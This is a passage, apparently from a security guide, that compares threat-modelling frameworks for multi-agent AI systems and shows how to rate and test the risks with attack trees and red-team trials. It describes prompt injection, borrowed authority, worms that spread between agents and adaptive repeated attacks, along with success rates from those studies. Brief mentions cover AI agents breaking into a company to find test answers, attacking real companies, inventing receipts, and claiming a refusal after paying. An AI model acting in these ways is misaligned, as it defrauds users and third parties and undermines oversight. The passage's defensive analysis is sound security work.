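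STRIDE and MAESTRO are procedures for working through a design. The OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS are lists to check a threat model against. NIST's documents mostly set out what an organisation should manage.

### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a kind of threat, and all six could occur at the dealership.

| Category | Example at the dealership |
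|---|---|
| Spoofing | An impostor's agent claims to act for the buyer |
| Tampering | Somebody alters a customer's file |
| Repudiation | The buyer denies that her assistant accepted the price, and no record can settle it |
| Information disclosure | The sales agent reveals another customer's loan application |
| Denial of service | Thousands of requests keep the sales agent too busy to answer |
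| Elevation of privilege | The buyer's assistant obtains a discount that only the finance agent may approve |

The team draws a data-flow diagram, much like the map described earlier, and considers which of the six threats could occur at each point. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) lists the four types of element in such a diagram: processes, data stores, data flows and external entities. An external entity is anything outside the system that exchanges data with it, so a visiting agent can appear as one. In the element-by-element version of STRIDE, the team checks a process such as the sales agent for all six threats, but usually checks an external entity only for spoofing and repudiation. Another version examines the interactions between elements instead.

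*TRACE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, notes that STRIDE can produce an unmanageable number of threats on a complicated diagram. It also objects that the six categories do not show "who the actor is or whether the action was authorised". The lack of an authorisation test matters for confused deputies, because the deputy does have permission to make the harmful request. Omitting the actor is partly an advantage, because a team can record "elevation of privilege" without assuming an attacker. STRIDE can therefore cover an agent that oversteps on its own.

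### OWASP's Top 10 and multi-agent guide

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the list, which OWASP (2025) presents as a "clear starting point" for reducing risk. The entries are goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure communication between agents (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), exploitation of people's trust in agents (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10).

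A team can check whether its threat model addresses each entry on the list. The list is short enough to do this in an afternoon, but its entries are broad. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a tool for tracking threats to MCP systems, criticises the list for being too abstract and not addressing what happens when several tools work together.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the foundation's longer catalogue of agent threats to systems with several agents. It describes these agents as coordinating to achieve "shared or distributed goals". That description fits the agents in Google's ADK repository and in ServiceNow's software. It fits the buyer and the dealership less well, because the buyer's assistant works toward a low price and the sales agent toward a high one.

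Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) argue in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* that the guide has gaps even for cooperating agents. Their proposed additions include unplanned covert coordination and unsafe escalation through delegation. The borrowed-authority attacks described earlier are a form of the delegation problem.

### MAESTRO

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a threat-modelling framework for engineers and researchers who build agents. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides a system into seven layers: the underlying model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. A team using it looks for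 threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross between layers.

Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, applies the method to the personal agent OpenClaw. Huang gives each threat a severity and a mitigation, and usually names the source file where it arises. Threats at the model layer include prompt injection through WhatsApp or Telegram, and those at the data layer include login tokens that OpenClaw stores without encryption. Huang also reports that OpenClaw had no monitoring for unusual behaviour and no regular safety testing.

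One entry, "Agent-to-Agent Communication Abuse", concerns a tool that OpenClaw sessions use to message one another. Huang rates the threat medium and recommends logging the messages and restricting which agents can communicate. AgentWorm spread readily between OpenClaw agents, so that rating looks low for anyone whose agent talks to other people's agents.

Huang could tie threats to particular files because OpenClaw's code is public. An employer can't do the same for Muse or a dot, because Meta and OpenAI keep those agents' models, memory and monitoring in-house. The employer would have to rely on the provider's documentation for most of the seven layers.

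SAS's *Threat modeling for agentic systems* (2025) recommends that a threat model record goals and instructions as well as trust boundaries. If two agents can exchange goals, one with a bad goal may pass it to the other. MAESTRO calls this a "goal misalignment cascade". On the map of the car purchase, writing each agent's goal beside its box would make the conflict between buyer and seller obvious.

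A threat model also goes out of date. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool called TITO that automatically applies MAESTRO's categories during a company's software builds. This should catch changes in the company's own code, but not a change that Meta makes to Muse.

### MITRE ATLAS and NIST

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of the attack, such as getting a password, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Defenders can check whether each technique would work on their system, or use the catalogue to describe an incident in terms other companies will recognise.

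ATLAS could describe many of the steps in the Hugging Face intrusion. But it starts from an adversary, so it probably wouldn't have led OpenAI to consider that agents might break into another company to find test answers.

NIST, the US standards institute, organises its AI Risk Management Framework around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework requires an organisation to identify its risks and make somebody responsible for them, but doesn't cover the technical work. A companion document from 2025 classifies attacks on AI models, including indirect prompt injection and worms that spread between agents. NIST's work on agents in 2026 included a request for information about securing them, which can gather advice from industry but doesn't give a team a method to follow.

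### A comparison of 16 frameworks

One response to the request, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026), scored 16 existing frameworks against a list of 193 threats. To build the list, the researchers had a generative AI model search detailed descriptions of multi-agent systems for threats and explain how each differed from the known risks of a single model. An NVIDIA-certified specialist reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates this produced, and the researchers grouped the results into 193 items in nine categories.

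The researchers scored each framework from 1 to 3 on every item, where 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific mitigation. They counted an item as covered if the framework scored at least 2 on it.

| Framework | Items covered | Items with a direct mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security documents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
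| ATFAA-SHIELD, a 2025 framework for AI agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covered 48.7% of the items, and the lowest-scoring framework, the Defense Innovation Unit's responsible AI guidelines, covered 6.2%. On average across all 16 frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism (the same agent can act differently on the same input), followed by data leakage and then the exploitation of trust between agents.

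OWASP ranked first, but it offered a direct mitigation for only 28 of the 193 items. A team that works through the OWASP list may therefore cover a threat by name without having a specific way to address it.

The percentages deserve less confidence. Many of the known attacks between agents begin with injection, but only 7 of the 193 items concern it, compared with 34 for non-determinism. A framework that ignored injection completely would lose less than four percentage points. The list also includes many threats to particular kinds of infrastructure, such as attacks that infer what one agent is doing from delays on a shared graphics processor. These may matter to a company that runs its own models, but not to a dealership that rents one. One of the five items that no framework covered is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all category that a framework could hardly address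 directly.

The paper's abstract also contradicts its results. It states that no framework covers a majority of any single category, but OWASP averaged 2.16 on identity and provenance. On a scale from 1 to 3, that average requires a score of at least 2 on at least 58% of the items. The abstract may have been meant to describe the averages across all 16 frameworks, which were low in every category.

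The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues can't help a team choose between STRIDE and MAESTRO, because STRIDE isn't among the 16 it covers and it counts MAESTRO as part of OWASP's documents. It also used the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which MITRE keeps updating.

### A test of STRIDE against MAESTRO

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Beyond the Mandate*. They studied version 0.2 of AP2, Google's payment protocol. The new version, released in April 2026, lets a buyer sign a set of limits and leave her shopping agent to complete the purchase later. The researchers used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats, then described the same protocol to STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, and checked how many of the 48 it found.

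| Kind of threat | Found fully | Found partly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what a transaction means | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Misusing authority | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupting tools, suppliers or trusted sources | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reusing or confusing the state of a transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **13** | **16** |

STRIDE-GPT found at least part of 32 threats, two-thirds of the total. It did best on misused authority, a kind of problem security engineers have dealt with for decades. It did worst on accountability, even though STRIDE has a category for repudiation. The accountability threats include a marketplace that conceals which seller set the terms, and legal duties to delete data that is needed as evidence in a dispute.

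The test favours MAESTRO because it uses a catalogue of threats built with MAESTRO, so any threat MAESTRO missed would show up only through STRIDE. STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat scenarios and none was new, which is mildly reassuring. But the test included only one run for each of five protocol setups, and an experienced person applying STRIDE might have done better.

The figure of 16 misses also depends heavily on a language model, which compared the two lists. The researchers checked the matches it found but not the misses. Two outside annotators then confirmed that the 16 were valid threats that didn't duplicate the matched ones, but this doesn't show that none of the 124 scenarios covered them. The true number of misses could therefore be lower than 16.

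### Which attack paths the frameworks name

In the table below, a framework "names" an attack path if one of its entries describes the path, and covers it "partly" if an entry fits only one step or effect. The OWASP wording comes from OWASP (2025), TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, and two summaries by the security vendor PointGuard AI, *OWASP ASI03* and *OWASP ASI07*. The MAESTRO wording comes from Huang's analysis of OpenClaw, except for the cascade that SAS describes.

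| Attack path | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a message | Partly: "Tampering" | Named: "Malicious content alters an agent's objectives" (ASI01) | Named: "Adversarial Prompt Injection via Messaging Channels" |
| Persuasion that breaks no rule | Partly: "Information disclosure", if private data leaks | Partly: "Agents misuse legitimate tools due to ambiguous prompts" (ASI02) | Partly: "Jailbreak via Multi-turn Context" |
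| Borrowing another agent's authority | Partly: "Elevation of privilege" | Named: "relays valid-looking instructions to a high-privilege peer" (ASI03) | Partly: "Messages between agents bypass normal authorization controls" |
| An impostor's agent card | Named: "Spoofing" | Named: "A2A registration spoofing" (ASI07) | Partly: "Sender identity may be forged" |
| A message that spreads through many agents | Absent: no category for spread | Partly: "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines" (ASI08) | Partly: "coordinate attacks across isolated sessions" |
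| An agent that oversteps with nobody attacking | Partly: "Elevation of privilege" | Named: "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" (ASI10) | Partly: "goal misalignment cascade" |
| Two agents that keep each other busy | Partly: "Denial of service" | Partly: "Cascading Failures" (ASI08) | Partly: "No Runtime Behavior Anomaly Detection" |
| A personal agent acting outside the company's logs | Partly: "Repudiation" | Partly: "an agent acts in an attribution gap" (ASI03) | Partly: "Insufficient Logging" |

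OWASP's list includes the most paths, among them the one with no malicious actor. Persuasion is harder to place. ASI09 concerns agents that mislead people, but the dealership's sales agent misleads another agent. ASI02 fits only loosely, because the buyer's prompt may have been clear. If her assistant pays $34,000 for a poor car, within her limit of $35,000, it has used the right tool for its intended purpose, and no entry in the table describes what went wrong.

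Other frameworks cover worms better. NIST's classification of attacks lists them, and Nguyen and colleagues gave ATLAS the highest score of any framework for its coverage of the exploitation of trust between agents.

### Five suspected gaps

STRIDE can represent an agent that the defender can't inspect as an external entity, but it attaches only spoofing and repudiation threats to that entity. An outside agent that proves its identity and keeps honest records can therefore look safe. To find the remaining threats, the team has to examine its own agent and consider what the outside agent might get it to do. The diagram also doesn't prompt anyone to consider that the outside agent's provider may later change its model, or that the outside agent may learn from each conversation.

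**Links between agents.** Existing methods handle a single link fairly well. STRIDE has a version for interactions, ASI07 covers messages between agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* applies MAESTRO to the protocol. Chains of links are harder to handle. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* recommends giving each agent in a chain narrower permissions than the one before it, but this often doesn't happen in practice. A team that checks the links one at a time could approve the link from the buyer's assistant to the sales agent and the link from the sales agent to the finance agent, yet miss the $28,000 sale.

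The framework leaves a gap where personal accounts fall outside the company's logs. Huang's logging entries concern the records of the OpenClaw installation under study, and their remedies assume that the defender can change that installation's settings. In the hotel example, a team can write "repudiation" next to the expense claim, but the framework doesn't explain how to get evidence from the provider of the employee's agent.

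**Agents that share a model.** The frameworks cover one threat to agents that share a model, which is a backdoor, or hidden behaviour, that somebody plants in the model during training. NIST's classification includes backdoors in shared models, and one item on Nguyen and colleagues' list describes how a single backdoored model could compromise all of a company's agents.

Neither deals with a buyer and a dealership that use the same commercial model. The dealership could test sales messages on its own copy until it found one that worked, without sending the buyer's assistant any of the failed attempts. Sharing also weakens checks, because a message that fools a company's agent may well fool the system that reviews the agent's decisions if both use the same model.

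**Network effects.** OWASP's ASI08 entry describes failures that grow as they pass between agents, and recommends circuit breakers, which cut a connection when something goes wrong. But it doesn't lead teams to estimate a worm's reproduction number. The false accusation in Microsoft's test is even harder to address, because the agents spread it by using the forum as intended.

### What the research papers leave out

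A company can't fill all of these gaps by reading research, because the papers have limits too. Aviv and colleagues exclude processing by card networks and card-issuing banks, because AP2 doesn't change it. They also assume that every company follows the protocol's cryptographic rules and that no language model controls the screen where the buyer approves a purchase. These limits are reasonable for a study of one protocol, but they mean that its demonstrations stop before anyone has to decide whether the buyer, the shop or the bank bears the loss.

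Other studies assume that only one side is dishonest. In *We Have All the Cards* only the cards can be malicious, and in ConVerse only the service agent can be. In practice, a personal agent could arrive at a dishonest dealership already carrying a worm. The dealership's agent might then be infected by the worm while cheating the buyer, and each side would have good reason to blame the other.

In their search of the A2A specification, Lotfi and colleagues assume that every participant follows its rules, so they leave out companies that implement them badly.

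Nguyen and colleagues left out threats that earlier publications had already documented for single models, so their list can supplement an ordinary AI threat model but not replace it.

### The case that existing methods are enough

Many security engineers would say that agents need better security work rather than new frameworks. The confused deputy problem is decades old, and the errors in Google's ADK repository and MCP toolbox were familiar. Hackerbot-claw and the agents that broke into Hugging Face also relied on ordinary security weaknesses. If the owners of these systems had fully applied existing methods, they could have prevented much of the damage without knowing anything about language models.

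The frameworks partly support this view. *MCPThreatHive* argues that STRIDE doesn't naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning, but also reports that another taxonomy fits all 38 of its MCP threats into STRIDE's six categories. STRIDE-GPT found eight of the nine authority threats in AP2, at least in part. AWS already advises customers to sort their agents into public, internal and privileged zones, block network connections between zones unless there is a reason to allow them, and list which agents may call each privileged agent. The dealership could use that design to keep its sales agent from reaching its finance agent directly.

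Inventing methods also has a drawback, because using them takes time from other work. A team with a spare week would probably do more good by removing permissions that its agents don't need than by going through 1,700 machine-generated threats. Limits on permissions did the most to protect Datadog from hackerbot-claw.

It is easier to fit a known threat into a category than to use the category to find a new one. Once somebody has described a worm, a team can classify each step as tampering or elevation of privilege, but it wouldn't have found the worm by starting from those categories. The 16 threats that STRIDE-GPT apparently missed may be examples of this, because several of them concern responsibility and would fit under STRIDE's repudiation category.

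In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, an attack gets past every permission check. A buyer asks her shopping agent for a camera costing no more than $50. The company that runs the agent has loosened the rule for comparing purchases with the buyer's request. According to the merchant's catalogue, a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", so the agent prepares a document with the higher limit. The approval screen presents the extra $30 as a normal part of checkout, and the buyer signs. The merchant then charges $80, which passes the checks because the signatures are valid and the price is within the limit she approved.

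Ordinary software can fix this by comparing the limit in the document with the one the buyer gave and rejecting any increase she didn't explicitly request. An engineer could have written this check years ago, but only after realising that a shop might persuade the buyer's agent to raise her limit. The view that existing controls are enough is therefore stronger than the view that existing threat lists are enough.

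Applied fully, existing methods do answer several of the suspected gaps:

- **Borrowed authority inside one company.** The company controls both agents and can check who caused each request.
- **Agents that overstep.** A permission limit works the same way whatever the agent's motive, provided the agent can't find another credential or a flaw in the system.
- **Harmful actions by an agent after a conversation with a stranger.** The company doesn't need to inspect the visitor to restrict what its own agent can do.

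They help much less where no single organisation controls both ends. An employer can't put an employee's private mailbox in an AWS zone, and two companies may use incompatible agent identity systems. OpenClaw's container setting, an ordinary security control, stopped AgentWorm completely, but a company can't turn it on for agents that belong to its employees' friends. Permissions also can't prevent an agent from making a bad deal within its limits, or reveal that both sides depend on the same model.

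A company could reasonably start with STRIDE and its own map, use OWASP's ten entries to look for omissions, and add four questions wherever an outside or personal agent appears:

- What could the other agent persuade ours to do without either of them exceeding its permissions?
- Which records would we need after an incident, and who holds them?
- If our agent accepted a malicious message, how many other agents could it pass the message to?
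- Does the other agent, or the system checking ours, run on the same model?

The answer about records would probably change the design for handling the employee's expense claim. Her employer could require the hotel's original invoice before paying, even for claims under $500.

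## Rating and testing the risks

The employer in the hotel example can now list many ways its expense agent might pay a false claim. To choose which to deal with first, it needs to estimate how likely each is and how much harm it would do. The first estimates will be guesses, and the employer can then run tests to replace the guesses that matter most.

### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to reach one harmful goal. The goal is at the top, and each level below breaks it into smaller steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. A burglar can open it by picking the lock, cutting through the door or learning the combination. Learning the combination by eavesdropping works only if the owner says it aloud and the burglar overhears it. The tree marks alternatives with OR and steps that are all required with AND.

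Once a team has estimated a value for each of the lowest steps, it can calculate the value of the goal. To find the cheapest attack, it adds up the costs of steps that are all required and, where there are alternatives, picks the cheapest. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022), by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, explains similar rules for probabilities. The team multiplies the chances of required steps, so a route that needs two steps with chances of 95% and 1% has a 0.95% chance of success. For alternatives, it can use the chance of the attacker's best single route or calculate the chance that at least one route works. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance, the first method gives 30% and the second gives 51%, the chance of success for an attacker who tries both.

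When two routes share a step, treating them as independent overstates the chance that at least one works. Suppose two routes start with different steps that each work half the time, and both then have to get past the same check, which fails half the time. The chance that at least one first step works is 75%, and the check then fails half the time, so the chance that at least one route works is 37.5%. If the team treats the routes as independent, each has a 25% chance and the combined figure comes out at 44%, because the single check is counted as two. The expense agent is a shared step of this kind, since every false claim has to pass it.

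Drawing the tree can be useful even without numbers. Schneier drew one for PGP, an email encryption program, and concluded that the length of its encryption keys hardly mattered, because stealing a user's passphrase was much easier than breaking the encryption.

### MATRA: a personal agent with a customer database

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies attack trees to a personal agent. Its imagined user is a developer who runs a small online booking business and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails, run commands and query the live database. The developer instructs OpenClaw through the chat app Telegram.

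The researchers list seven assets: login credentials, messaging accounts, work files, the agent's memory, the agent software, the database and the business's customers. They ask how badly the business would suffer if somebody exposed, altered or disabled each one. This produces nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with a high impact. The possible causes are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident.

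Each scenario is the top of a tree with two required objectives. To steal customer data, for example, an attacker has to manipulate the model and also get the data out. Each objective branches into the routes that exist in this system. The researchers rate each route low, moderate or high by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires and considering the controls already in place. An objective takes the highest rating among its alternative routes. The scenario's likelihood is the lower of the two objectives' ratings, because the attack fails if either objective does. A lookup table combines this likelihood with the impact to give a score from 1 to 9.

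| Scenario | Control | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals other customers' data | A sandbox that cuts off the network | 9 | 9 |
| A customer steals other customers' data | The sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and a filter on links in the agent's replies | 9 | 3 |
| A competitor overloads the database through the agent | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
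| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

The sandbox alone doesn't lower the first score, because OpenClaw's email tool runs outside it and the agent's Telegram replies could also carry data out. A team that recorded only that sandboxing was on would have missed both routes.

The scores are expert judgements, and nobody attacked the system to check them. They are useful for ranking risks, but a score of 9 doesn't mean harm is three times as likely as with a score of 3. The 6 for corrupted records is also debatable. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of accidental corruption as moderate, but the scenario uses their high rating for deliberate corruption. With a moderate impact, the score in their table would be 4 before the control and 2 after it.

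The score doesn't account for the work an agent can't do with read-only access. In the researchers' example, a developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and it mistakenly cancels paid ones too. Read-only access would prevent that mistake, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings.

Because the method takes only the highest rating among alternative routes, five moderate routes score the same as one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that this can understate the risk, and recommend also looking at all feasible routes. They have applied the method only to a single agent, so it doesn't yet cover an attack that one agent passes to another.

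### The expense claim in numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the employer's staff make 2,000 trips a year, and the team estimates the chance of each step on one trip, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The middle column describes the current system, in which the employee's agent files claims by itself. In the last column, the employer has removed the link between her agent and the expense agent, so she files each claim herself.

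| Step | Her agent files the claim | She files the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile message arrives | 5% | 5% |
| Her agent obeys and prepares a false claim | 10% | 10% |
| She files it without noticing | Not needed | 20% |
| The expense agent accepts it | 40% | 40% |
| No later check stops the payment | 50% | 50% |
| **All of them** | **0.1%** | **0.02%** |

In the current system, the chance of a false payment is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.001 per claim, or about two false payments a year. With a limit of $500 per claim, that is at most about $1,000 a year. Removing the link cuts expected false payments to one every two and a half years. This might not be worthwhile, because it saves at most $800 a year and staff would have to file 2,000 claims by hand. The answer would be different for the purchasing agent that changes suppliers' bank details, because a single successful attack there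 could cost far more.

Because the team multiplies the steps, halving any one of them halves the result. The employer can therefore work on whichever step is cheapest to change, even if it doesn't involve a language model.

The result is also very sensitive to the guesses. If all four are half the true value, the true figure is 32 false payments a year, and if all four are double the true value, it is one every eight years. The team should therefore write down this range as well as the estimate of two a year.

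The tree needs another branch for false claims that involve no attacker. If her agent invents a missing receipt on 0.5% of trips, the expense agent and the later check receive as many false claims from this cause as from hostile messages. This roughly doubles the total, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would remove only about half of the risk.

### Attackers who try again

The 10% chance that her agent obeys assumes one hostile message per trip. If the hotel's agent sends five independent messages, the chance that at least one works is about 41%, and the risk per trip rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Repeated attempts are likely to succeed even against a much better agent. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

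With repeated attempts, an attacker's chance of success often grows more slowly than this formula predicts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five hijacking tasks on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 worked 78.6% of the time. If those attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. Some attacks probably don't work on a given task, however often the attacker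 repeats them.

An attacker that learns from earlier tries can succeed more often than one that repeats the same attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave an attacking model up to 15 tries at each of 21 tasks. The attacker could read the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each time. On the first try, the success rate was zero against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth, it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively.

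Those totals don't prove that the attackers learned, because a constant success rate of about 0.6% per try could plausibly produce the figures for Opus and GPT-5.4. A separate experiment on three of the tasks is better evidence of learning. With the same limit of 15 tries, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, and those that couldn't won none of 36.

A team should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 50 attempts instead of calculating the later figures from the first. It also needs to decide how many attempts its own system would allow. The employer could limit claims per trip, but not how many emails a hotel sends to an employee's private mailbox.

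### Agents that fail together

Multiplying 10% by 40% is correct only if the team measured the 40% on claims that had already fooled the employee's agent, rather than on a general sample of false claims. If both agents run on the same model, a false claim that fools one is more likely to fool the other. If the expense agent accepts 90% of false claims from a hijacked copy of its own model, the risk per trip is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 0.23%, more than twice the original estimate.

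Wrongly assuming that two checks fail independently understates the risk by a larger factor when the checks are more accurate. Two independent checks that each miss one in 100 false claims would together miss one in 10,000. If both miss the same claims, the second check adds nothing, and together they still miss one in 100.

Jain and colleagues measured something close to this by replaying 62 successful attacks. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had first worked on, but in only 12% against the other two models. The replays used the same task each time, so they don't directly show how often one attack would work on two agents with different jobs.

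So using a second company's model should help, but it doesn't make the failures independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. These correlations overstate the problem, because even good forecasters all miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

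The choice of second model matters too. In Jain and colleagues' replays, attacks that had worked against GPT-5.4 also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had worked against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks on robust models tended to transfer to weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the employer checks its expense agent with a cheaper, weaker model from another company, an attack that works on the agent may well work on the checking model too.

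### A test for a pair of agents

A company can't find these joint failures by testing each agent separately. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and some of the failures happened only because one agent trusted another's message. Four defences in the system's design cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

For the expense claim, the test should put the attacker on each side in turn and also include runs with no attacker.

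| Who attacks | Who is the target | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's agent | The employee's agent | It files a false claim or sends out her mail |
| The employee's agent | The expense agent | It pays a false claim or reveals a colleague's |
| The expense agent | The employee's agent | It hands over private mail that the claim doesn't need |
| Nobody | Both | They fail to complete an honest claim, or pay the wrong amount |

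In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that spreading an attack over several steps of a task, rather than injecting a single message, raised the success rate against GPT-5.1 from 2% to 21.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both versions every time.

The test should also cover one long conversation and many short ones, because an agent's memory can change the result. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%. An attacker who can start a new conversation whenever one goes badly avoids that disadvantage.

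The attacker should also adapt to the particular agents. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, which is good practice because an attack tuned to one task may fail on others.

Both agents should have the permissions, tools and memory they have in real use, but with fake money and copies of the data. The team should also confirm that the test system can't reach the internet, since a mistake about this led Claude models to attack real companies. The published test closest to the expense claim is one of Jain and colleagues' tasks, in which an attacker writes the justification for an expense and an AI reviewer decides whether to approve it. The attackers won 2 of 45 battles. But the reviewer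 could only write down a decision, and the test didn't include an employee's agent that could make the claim look genuine.

The team should include runs without an attacker because an expense agent that rejects everything would pass the security test. It should also check that the attacked runs finish. In *INFUSE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and the paper warns against treating the figure as evidence of robustness.

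The team should judge each run by what the agents did, because an agent may say it has refused after it has paid. For the expense claim, that means checking the test payment system for a false payment and the outgoing messages for private data. Judging from the text alone can also give different results depending on the method. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged 19.6% of runs compromised, while a set of fixed rules gave 15.4%. A person or a model will still need to judge whether a sentence reveals a medical condition without naming it.

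Finally, testers should report a separate rate for each kind of failure. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate in Jain and colleagues' main test, but it revealed a previous user's secret in 9 of 15 battles. A company whose agent serves many customers would miss that risk if it saw only the overall rate.

### How many trials are enough

If a test finds no failures, the number of trials limits what the team can conclude. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a rule for this. After n independent operations without a particular complication, the complication rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule works for n above about 30. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time.

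| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Zero failures in 300 trials does not rule out an attack that works 1% of the time, and such an attack has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

The trials also have to be independent. If the team sends each of 10 messages 30 times, it has 300 trials but only 10 different attacks. If none of them works, as many as a quarter of similar messages could still work. The team would usually learn more from testing additional messages than from repeating the same ones.

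Testing the whole chain can take many runs. To show that fewer than 0.1% of trips lead to a false payment, the employer would need about 3,000 simulated trips without a false payment, and most of those trips would contain no hostile message. It would need fewer runs if it started each one with a hostile message and then multiplied the rate of false payments by 5%, the estimated share of trips with such a message. Testing each agent separately would take even fewer runs, but the employer would again have to assume that the agents fail independently.

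### What a passing test leaves open

Passing a test shows only that a system resisted the attackers used in that test. Jain and colleagues found about twice as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best single one, though they also used three times as many battles. People may find attacks that these models miss, partly because some models refuse to write attacks. In the competition that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models.

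A pass applies only to the versions tested, and Meta or OpenAI could change the employee's agent the next day without telling her employer. The employer could rerun a small fixed set of attacks every week and the full test after any change it knows about. Even then, it will encounter agents it has never tested, and a test with two agents can't measure how far a worm would spread among 20.

Tests also can't supply the first number in the expense table, the 5% chance that a hostile message arrives, because it depends on what real attackers do. A test measures only how often an attack works once it has started. The employer can improve the 5% guess only by recording the messages its agents receive, and many of the relevant messages go to mailboxes it can't see.

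## Choosing controls and tracing an attack afterwards

An employer can't see what strangers send to its employees' private mailboxes, but it can decide what the employees' agents may do inside the company. It can also keep records, limit what its own agents accept, and prepare to cut off an agent that causes trouble.

### Rules for employees' personal agents

An employer has four main options and can use different ones for different jobs. One is a gateway, a checkpoint that receives every request from an agent and either forwards or blocks it.

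| Policy | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid personal agents | Known agents reaching work accounts | The work the agents would have done | Employees use them anyway, often through a browser |
| Register them | Confusion about which agents exist and whom to call | Time to keep the list current | A registered agent still has all its user's permissions |
| Give each one a separate, limited account | An agent acting with its user's full authority | Setting up accounts, and some tasks no longer work | An employee shares her own password to get those tasks done |
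| Admit them only through a gateway | Requests that break the company's rules | Building the gateway and maintaining its rules | An agent that signs in as the employee goes around it |

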